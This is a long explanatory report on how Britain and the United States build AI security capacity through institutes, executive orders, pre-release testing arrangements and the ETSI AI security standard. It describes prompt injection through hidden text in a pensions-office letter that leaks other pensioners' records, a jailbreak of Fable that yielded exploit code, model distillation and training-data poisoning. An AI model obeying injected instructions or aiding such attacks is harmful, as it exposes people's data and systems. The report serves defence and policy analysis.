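# How governments build national capacity in AI security: standards, tools and specialist staff

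## What does national capacity in AI security consist of?

National capacity in AI security is a state's ability to use its own resources to protect AI systems from attack, theft and tampering, and to defend other systems against attackers who use AI. Those resources are staff, tools, institutions, legal powers and access to AI models. Governments began to assemble them in 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States set up the first public institutes for testing advanced AI. These two countries have also published the most about what they have built since.

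Much of the effort concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. Current ones write software, find mistakes in other people's code, and carry out long tasks on a computer network with little supervision. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang can both use such a model, and a rival company or state may want to steal it.

### What the term means

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive of 5 June 2026 on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, defines AI security as protection that ensures "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems", from design through deployment. The protection has to cover every layer: chips and servers, data, models, and the applications that run on them. Computer security specialists have used these three terms for decades, but each takes a slightly unusual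 form when applied to an AI model.

Confidentiality means keeping information, including the model itself, from people who have no right to it. Somebody who wants a copy of a model can ask it a very large number of questions and train a second model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, and it requires no break-in. The memorandum directs several parts of government, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, to help willing companies resist it.

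Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system. An attacker who slips a few documents into a model's training data might teach the model to approve one piece of malicious code while behaving normally otherwise.

Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attack that knocks out a data centre is the obvious threat, but the White House was also concerned about suppliers. It ordered agencies to ensure, by contract if necessary, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. On this reading, a supplier that can switch off its own model remotely is the same kind of security problem as a hostile state.

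General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, gave a plainer definition when he announced the agency's AI Security Center in 2023. According to the US Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, he said AI security is about protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong ...". Learning and doing the wrong thing are failures of integrity, and revealing it is a failure of confidentiality. Nakasone does not mention availability in this phrase, though the longer statement that Breaking Defense printed also mentions digital attacks, theft and damage.

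In all these American definitions, the AI system is what needs protection. British ministers have used "AI security" differently. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained to a parliamentary committee why the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). He wrote of "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud. In this usage, AI is a possible weapon and the public needs protection from it. American and British officials can therefore agree that AI security matters but have quite different work in mind.

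The two usages overlap in cyber security, which involves both protecting AI systems and defending against people who attack with them. Weapons and biology require other specialists and often other institutions. In October 2026, for instance, the British government announced a separate laboratory for AI and biological threats.

### Three jobs

Within cyber security, the term "AI security" covers three jobs: securing AI systems, defending with AI, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The clearest version of this division is in the Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations of any kind, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025.

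NSPM-11 defines the job of securing AI systems. One task is to check where a model's training data came from and whether anyone has altered it since. The NSA (2025) published joint guidance on this in May 2025, covering the data that developers use to train AI systems and the data those systems later operate on.

Defending against attackers who use AI is mostly ordinary cyber security at a faster pace. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in an AI system that an attacker could use, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. If a model can find a vulnerability and write the attack within hours, an office that takes a month to install patches is exposed for most of that month. In the United States, much of the work of speeding up defence falls to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence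 Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) has CISA issue binding directives that make civilian federal agencies improve their defences more quickly, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical and policy specialists in federal offices.

This second job extends well beyond the users of AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. Even a dental practice that has never bought an AI product runs software with flaws.

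The third job is using AI for defence, most obviously to scan for vulnerabilities. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the British government promised £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It put another £60 million into a "National Cyber Shield", which is to use agentic AI (software that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself).

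Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the NIST draft, expects that "every organization will have to deal with all three". The jobs overlap. When a government uses an AI agent to scan a power company's network, someone must also secure the agent, because it holds a list of the network's weak points.

### The parts of capacity, and one flaw

To do these jobs a state needs four things that it can build up over time:

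- **Standards** are agreed written sets of requirements. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.
- **Testing tools** include evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people can practise attack and defence without harming anyone.
- **Vulnerability discovery** is the search for flaws. It often takes the form of red teaming, in which testers try, with permission, to make a system fail so that its owner can fix the weakness.
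- **Staff** do all of this work, and decide what to do about the results.

A hypothetical case shows how much standards, tools and specialist staff depend on one another. Suppose a pensions office buys an AI assistant that reads letters from the public, looks up the sender's record and drafts a reply. A member of a government red team sends in a letter with an instruction in white text on a white background, which a human reader would not see. The instruction is to include the records of three other pensioners in the reply, and the assistant's draft contains them. The assistant cannot reliably distinguish the content of a document from instructions it should follow.

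Finding this required someone who understands both computer intrusion and language models, which few civil servants do. It also required permission to attack the assistant and a working copy of it.

A single success could be a fluke, so the testers write 400 variants of the letter, run them all, and find that 90 work. The red team's trick is now an evaluation, and the office can judge any repair by how far it lowers that number.

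The report then goes to a clearinghouse, which collects vulnerability reports, checks them and coordinates the fixes. Its staff do triage, which means deciding which reported flaws are real and which to fix first. If a thousand other reports arrive in the same month, many of them generated by automated scanners and many of them wrong, the pensions flaw waits until somebody has time to reproduce it. A country that bought excellent scanning tools but hired nobody to read the results would not know which of the reported flaws were real.

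The next step is to fix the flaw, which the government cannot do alone. The supplier of the assistant adds a filter that strips out hidden text. The company that developed the underlying model trains it to ignore instructions in letters. When the testers run their 400 variants again, six still work, because a sender can also write the instruction in visible text and polite English. The supplier finally closes the gap by restricting the assistant so that it can open only the record of the person who wrote the letter. A hostile instruction may still get through, but it cannot make the assistant open anyone else's record.

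Fifty other public offices have bought similar assistants from other suppliers, and none of them has heard about the letter. A standard for all these offices can require that an assistant that reads documents from outsiders has access only to the records its task requires, and that the supplier tests it with hostile letters before delivery. The people who write the standard need the test results, because without them they might well have required the filter, which did not solve the problem. Offices that buy under the standard also need the tests, to check suppliers' claims. When a supplier moves to a newer model, somebody has to run all the tests again, because results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

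The American directives of June 2026 ask for nearly every link in this chain. The White House gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to draw up baseline AI security practices, submit standard testing methods, and form partnerships with AI companies that may include joint red-team exercises. In the same period, the government's personnel office was to start work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of outside experts that agencies could call on. The memorandum also asks for plans for an AI test range. The executive order adds a Treasury-led clearinghouse that is to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to scan software, confirm findings and prioritize patches. These orders are still a long way from working capacity, and the memorandum's implementation depends on funding from Congress.

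### The main bodies

Five organisations recur throughout the British and American efforts.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests frontier models, researches safeguards, informs policymakers |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Part of GCHQ, the UK signals intelligence agency | Acts as national technical authority for cyber security, including AI; publishes guidance and helps victims of attacks |
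| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; CAISSI since the second half of 2026) | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | Evaluates American models under voluntary agreements with developers, and also evaluates foreign models |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Runs cyber defence for most civilian federal agencies; guides 16 critical infrastructure sectors |
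| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense | Gathers signals intelligence; helps secure classified and military networks; runs a centre for AI security |

AISI and CAISI developed their expertise by studying AI models, and the other three by defending networks. Few organisations had both kinds of expertise before 2023. AISI, the British institute, reports more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's allocation of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

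The boundaries in the table are less settled than they look, at least in the United States. Under the executive order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. NIST, the parent of CAISI, has only a consulting role in that benchmark. This surprised some observers because CAISI's job is to test models. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate them. Horizon notes that the Treasury, which leads the new clearinghouse, had almost no role in AI policy six months earlier.

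### From safety to security, 2023 to 2026

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in September 2023. Two months later Britain founded what Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes as the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute. President Joe Biden established the US AI Safety Institute the same month, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. At the time, both civilian institutes had "safety" in their names, a broader word than the NSA's "security" because it could include accidents, bias and misuse.

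Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Thian saw a move away from building reliable and ethical AI and towards fighting crime and security threats. But Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. The institute's later programme gives Kyle and Hogarth some support, as its work seems to have narrowed less than its name. It still lists research on alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, and it has published a large study of how AI persuades people.

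The United States followed on 3 June 2025 with a sharper political message. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented CAISI as the "pro-innovation, pro-science" successor to the AI Safety Institute. CAISI's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported, and it would also examine foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The centre stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing.

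Accidents stayed on the agenda after the word "safety" was dropped. A year later, the White House defined "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions and unintentional loss of data as well as attacks.

Cyber security became as urgent as it is now because of Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. On the same day, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest American banks. Horizon recounts that he described the model's capabilities as a "step function change". The executive order and NSPM-11 followed in the first week of June. By October CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used that name in reporting a plan to move three of its officials. The NSA now calls its own centre the Super Intelligence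 Security Center, following President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's tasks are still recognisable: to detect and counter vulnerabilities, to work with industry and experts, and to develop and promote good security practice.

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced the vulnerability centre, the National Cyber Shield and an additional £120 million for Britain's AISI, part of it for developing technical standards. The NCSC published its warning to all organisations in December.

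## What can a government do that AI companies cannot, and what does it need from them?

Governments are trying to secure a technology that private companies build, own and mostly understand better than officials do. This is unusual for something so important to national security. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of Pentagon research, but companies have dominated modern AI from the start. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Center for a New American Security, November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers call managing AI risk "a public problem in private hands". By their figures, the United States has 74.4 per cent of the world's computing power, and private firms own almost 94 per cent of that.

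### The case for public leadership

An AI company can see what its customers ask its models to do, but it usually cannot see which networks a foreign intelligence service has already entered or which steps of an attack that service finds difficult. Agencies such as the NSA and GCHQ collect this information and keep most of it secret. With it, a tester can check whether a new model would help a particular adversary overcome a particular obstacle, as well as whether the model is good at hacking in general.

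Companies also have a conflict of interest. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model loses sales for every week it delays the launch, and a rival may launch in the meantime. Government testers have no revenue that depends on what they find. Egan and colleagues argue that companies know too little about national security to manage the risks from such abilities, and have too little commercial incentive to do so.

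Some systems matter a great deal to the public, but protecting them earns very little. In an executive order of June 2026, the White House told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A small water company can hardly afford a specialist to run such a model.

Only a state can prosecute criminals, though a company can close their accounts. The same order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing statutes on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. A legislature can also require companies to hand over information. Egan and colleagues wrote that voluntary sharing already faced hurdles in 2025 and would probably prove insufficient as companies came to have more to lose from transparency. They wanted the White House science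 office to prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case the voluntary arrangements failed.

### Leaving it to companies, or working with them

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has argued that industry should lead because companies disclose and patch flaws faster than a government can organise.

Events in April 2026 show that AI companies can act faster than governments. Anthropic announced its Mythos model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations early access so that they can find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) cites one early find: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine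 running it just by connecting to it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reports that by 16 April Anthropic's head for the UK was promising British financial institutions access within a week. The White House did not order a federal clearinghouse for such flaws until 2 June.

But Anthropic decided who would get this protection and when. British banks, which public authorities supervise closely, had to wait for an American company to reach them. Kertai and Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, wanted the government to extend the same defences to energy, water, transport and health care. They proposed that agencies and AI companies test models together against realistic attack scenarios and share intelligence about new techniques, and that Congress pay for a one-time $500 million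 matching credit programme to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems.

The Trump administration adopted something close to this in June, without the $500 million. It asked its budget office to check whether any existing grant programme had money for AI vulnerability detection. This kind of partnership is easy to announce, but the government gets only what the companies agree to provide.

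### What a government needs from the companies

Governments first need access to a model before its release, because officials who start testing on launch day learn only what attackers can already use. They also need deeper access than an ordinary customer gets, including a version with the safety filters off, which only the developer can supply. AISI, the British institute, explains in its *Incident Report* that it tests models for cyber misuse with some safety filters disabled and a connection to the open internet. If a model refuses to attack a test network, the tester learns something about its safeguards but very little about what it could do without them.

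Governments also need technical detail and computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company promised American officials at the end of June, and the list is a fair guide to what a government cannot easily get by itself:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them;
- Anthropic's own technical staff, to work beside the government's testers;
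- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards;
- threat reports in advance of publication;
- "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

The last item matters because a serious test may involve running an agent against a simulated network many times, for hours at a time. But a government that examines a company's model on the company's computers, with help from the company's staff, is less independent than the case for public leadership assumes.

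In the United States, most of this access rests on voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to join, in 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026), a machine-written article on the news site The Machine Herald. These agreements brought the number of large American developers in the programme to five. CAISI's staff evaluate the companies' models for national security risks in classified environments before release. Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI's influence depends on the developers' wish to stay on good terms with Washington.

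### Executive Order 14409

President Trump tried to put this cooperation on a regular footing with his order of 2 June, Executive Order 14409. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) noted that its text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. Section 2 covers the defence of existing computer systems, including military, intelligence and civilian networks, the clearinghouse, and more hiring of cyber security specialists. Section 4 contains the instruction to prosecutors. Section 3 deals with the models themselves and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process.

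1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures the cyber abilities of AI models. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
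3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

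The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. The threshold is based only on cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

Keeping the benchmark secret is partly justified because public tests of hacking ability have become too easy. David Slater, co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Developers cannot easily train a model to pass a test they have never seen, and a secret test can draw on what intelligence agencies know about real attacks. However, secrecy also prevents a developer from checking for itself whether its model exceeds the threshold.

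The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not remove any power they have under other laws.

### Eighteen days in June

The administration used one of those other powers ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went on general sale, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

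After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to cut off Mythos 5 and Fable from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, and gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

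The legal basis was export control law, which governments use to restrict the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad. Lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown write in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, if that is what the directive did. The department also counted remote use of the model as an export, although it had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the question as unsettled. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

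The episode gives mixed evidence about public leadership. The government had the legal power to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening with a single letter, but the evidence for its technical judgement is much weaker. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same attack code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government could not withdraw in the same way. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly. Tech Policy Press reported that a group of cyber security leaders organised by Alex Stamos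 publicly urged the administration to reverse course. Secret intelligence played no visible part, since the warning came from researchers at another company.

The episode also weakens the industry's case. Anthropic's testers had worked on Fable's safeguards for weeks and still missed the technique that Amazon found, though the company then trained a filter that blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic itself wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", but objected that this directive met none of those conditions.

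Commerce lifted the ban in return for commitments from Anthropic. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the letter of 30 June cited the company's commitments to report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases future ones. The department reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments. Anthropic's cooperation is still voluntary in the sense that no statute requires it.

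On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary "in name only", because no developer could refuse such a request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. That seems right as a description of June and July, although OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step and the delay was only 12 days. Even a government with no stake in a model's sales can be in a dispute with its developer, and the paper doubts that this administration is a neutral referee because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since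 February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk".

### The framework since August 2026

Officials finished the framework on time but did not publish it. Observers had expected to see the details, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

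On 4 August the administration presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies in the room agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both can be true if the companies agreed without signing anything. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, in which case it would change little for developers whose models CAISI was already testing.

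It makes more difference to everyone else. A small company that has not seen the terms has to decide whether to join a scheme without knowing what that involves, and it may not know whether its model is near the threshold. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a left-right coalition wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. These developers arguably need the preview most, because they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it if officials object, as Anthropic did.

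The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. That day, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the government is keeping to the 30-day limit or treating competitors alike.

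### Countries that rely on foreign models

Conner's last question matters a lot in London and Brussels. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) pointed out that the June directive made no exception for allies. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet AISI's British staff counted as foreign nationals under the directive. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observed that the ban also applied to cyber defenders in partner countries. When the controls ended, American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could have it.

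A government that builds its cyber defences on an American model therefore risks losing access to it, and no contract with the developer can remove that risk. An article in Lawfare argues that other governments learned this from the ban, and that many will turn to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise cannot be a reaction to a ban that lasted 18 days, and the choices of developers looking for cheap models are a poor guide to what a defence ministry will buy. A foreign government cannot withdraw a model that has already been downloaded, but the buyer has to check that nobody has tampered with it, which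 takes specialist testing staff that few countries have.

Britain has such staff, but they need models to test. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved Glasswing partners without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just the previous week. That test is good evidence that the secret framework does not bar all sharing with foreign governments, but it does not explain why Anthropic acted differently.

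The European Union was further behind in getting access. Its cyber security agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either and began testing the older Mythos 5 that same week after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Observers differed over what had gone wrong in the British case. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it was "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, regarded it as a loss for safety generally, because he thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. On that view, the United States also loses when AISI does not have access to the model.

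Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In Britain this would only partly work. Parliament could make a test by AISI a condition of selling a model in the country, and a developer that wanted British customers would probably comply. But a developer could leave Britain out of a restricted launch, and British law could not override an American ban on exporting the model.

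## How does government advice become an AI security standard?

A government's access to a frontier model depends on the developer's goodwill and the politics of the developer's home country. A security standard gives a government some influence without that access, because it sets out how any organisation that builds or runs an AI system should protect it. But a standard starts out voluntary, and officials who want to make it binding have to take it through several more steps, most of which other people control.

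### The steps from advice to obligation

A standard usually starts as guidance, in which an agency's specialists write down what they think competent organisations should do. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, published such guidance for AI with its American counterpart, CISA, in November 2023. An agency can issue guidance as soon as its experts and partners agree on it. But organisations can choose which parts to follow, and nobody can easily check whether they have followed them.

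A ministry can turn the advice into a code of practice, a numbered list of statements specific enough that an organisation can tell whether it meets each one. Ministries normally consult the public first, which adds months.

The next two steps happen in a standards body, where companies, governments and researchers agree on technical documents. The body's committee approves a technical specification, but a formal standard needs wider consent, which in Europe means a vote by the national standards organisations.

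Finally, a procurement rule or a law can make the standard compulsory. A public buyer can write it into contracts without new legislation, but this binds only companies that want the contracts, whereas a legislature can bind everyone. The European Union often uses an intermediate approach. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has formally cited in support of a law, regulators presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. The company may choose another method, but then it has to prove that this is good enough.

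| Step | Who decides | The British case |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A government agency | NCSC guidelines, November 2023 |
| Code of practice | A ministry, after consultation | Consultation from May 2024, code in January 2025 |
| Technical specification | A standards body's committee | ETSI TS 104 223, April 2025 |
| Formal standard | National standards organisations, by vote | ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 |
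| Procurement rule or law | A public buyer, regulator or legislature | None listed when Estonia adopted the standard |

Advice can also gain force without any formal step. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) tells its clients that documents from NIST, the American standards agency, are not binding but often influence what regulators expect and what buyers demand. A bank that ignores them may have to explain why to its regulator after a breach.

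### Britain's code of practice

In May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a plan for a voluntary British code, followed by a global standard based on it. DSIT argued that AI systems have weaknesses that ordinary software does not, such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in documents, and that organisations needed a clear minimum to aim for. Its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* counted 123 responses, mostly from organisations. The plan had the support of 80 per cent of respondents, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. Because the code was going to be voluntary, supporting it committed nobody to anything, so these figures are less impressive than they sound.

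DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, treats AI security as a branch of cyber security. Ministers used the term more broadly two weeks later, when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The code's 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Most principles name the groups primarily responsible for them. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy it in an organisation, and data custodians control the data it uses. One company can have all three roles. The code does not cover systems that academics build only for research.

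Each principle has provisions that use either "shall" or "should". "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim that it follows the code, and "should" marks a recommendation.

When an AI system interacts with other systems, one provision requires its developers and operators to give it only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. Limiting permissions is the fix that worked in the hypothetical pensions office, where the assistant could then open only the letter-writer's own record. The provision does not mention hidden text or any other trick, so it still applies when attackers invent a new one.

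Another requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. A hospital that downloads a model can calculate the hash itself and compare it with the published one to find out whether anybody altered the file on the way. The check is easy and reliable, but it cannot detect problems that arose before the developer calculated the hash.

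Poisoned training data is one such problem. The code says developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, "if at all", so it requires them to document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. They should also record at least the source, such as the address of each web page, and the time they collected it. If someone later reports that attackers tampered with a website in a particular week, the developer can check whether its data includes that site.

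The provisions on testing are weaker. They require developers to test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment, but only recommend using independent testers with relevant skills. A company can therefore meet the requirement by having its own staff do the testing.

The code is also vague about theft. Under the code, developers shall put "proportionate protections" in place where model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, and in effect the model itself) could be confidential. A start-up worried about a careless employee and a frontier developer targeted by foreign intelligence services could both claim to have done so. This vagueness is probably unavoidable in a baseline for all organisations, but the code therefore gives little guidance on how well the most valuable models should be guarded.

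### ETSI turns the code into a European standard

DSIT had planned from the start to take the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body based in France whose work now extends beyond Europe and telecommunications. DSIT (2025) announced on the day of publication that it would submit the text to ETSI's committee on securing AI. On 23 April, less than twelve weeks later, ETSI (2025) published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same 13 principles and a total of 72 provisions. The committee could move quickly because the text it received was finished and had already been through a consultation.

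The formal standard took longer. The national vote on EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard the day voting closed. That was just under 19 months after the British consultation began and about two years after the NCSC's original guidance.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps much of the British wording. The provision on permissions is identical, and independent testing is still only a recommendation. ETSI added notes connecting the British roles to the EU's AI Act, under which a developer can be a "provider" and a system operator can be a "deployer". The standard also lists two companion documents, a guide with examples and a specification for checking whether a system conforms. The specification could be more important than it looks, because certifiers cannot certify a system without an agreed way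 to check it.

ETSI's AI security standard has real safeguards against being written for the benefit of a few firms. A ministry wrote the first text, and anyone can download the result free of charge. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations, not companies, gave the final approval. These safeguards matter because critics often object that large companies dominate standards work. Committee meetings take up a lot of expert time, which a big technology company can spare and a small one cannot. ETSI's members are mostly companies, and the standard's references include documents from Google, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia and OpenAI as well as from government agencies.

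They do less about the related problem that large companies find it easier to comply. A five-person developer that wants to meet the standard needs an inventory of its assets, a vulnerability disclosure policy, a tested incident plan and a recovery plan, just as Google does. The companion guide, which grew out of one that DSIT wrote after respondents asked for help, may make compliance easier, but it does not reduce the number of requirements.

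Another objection is that each country will write its own version, so a company selling in ten countries will have to satisfy ten sets of rules. ETSI's procedure largely prevents this within Europe. National standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt or endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. DSIT also promised to update the British code to mirror the ETSI text. Nothing obliges the United States to do the same, though the European standard has some American sources. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it back to guidelines that the NCSC and CISA wrote together, and ETSI's references include NIST's AI risk framework and its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

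There is little evidence that anybody uses the standard. It has been valid in Estonia since 31 December 2025, according to its entry in the national catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Slovenia published it on 6 January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). Members of the European system must adopt such standards, so these dates are evidence that the procedure works, but they reveal very little about what companies do. The Estonian entry lists no related directive or regulation, so following the standard did not give a company any presumption that it complied with EU law. The Polish research institute NASK hosts a set of NCSC slides, NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, on its certification website, which suggests some interest in certification.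 The slides describe the NCSC as neither a policy department nor a regulator, and it can only advise companies to follow the code it helped to write. There seems to be no public count of the companies that follow it.

### Profiles and overlays in the United States

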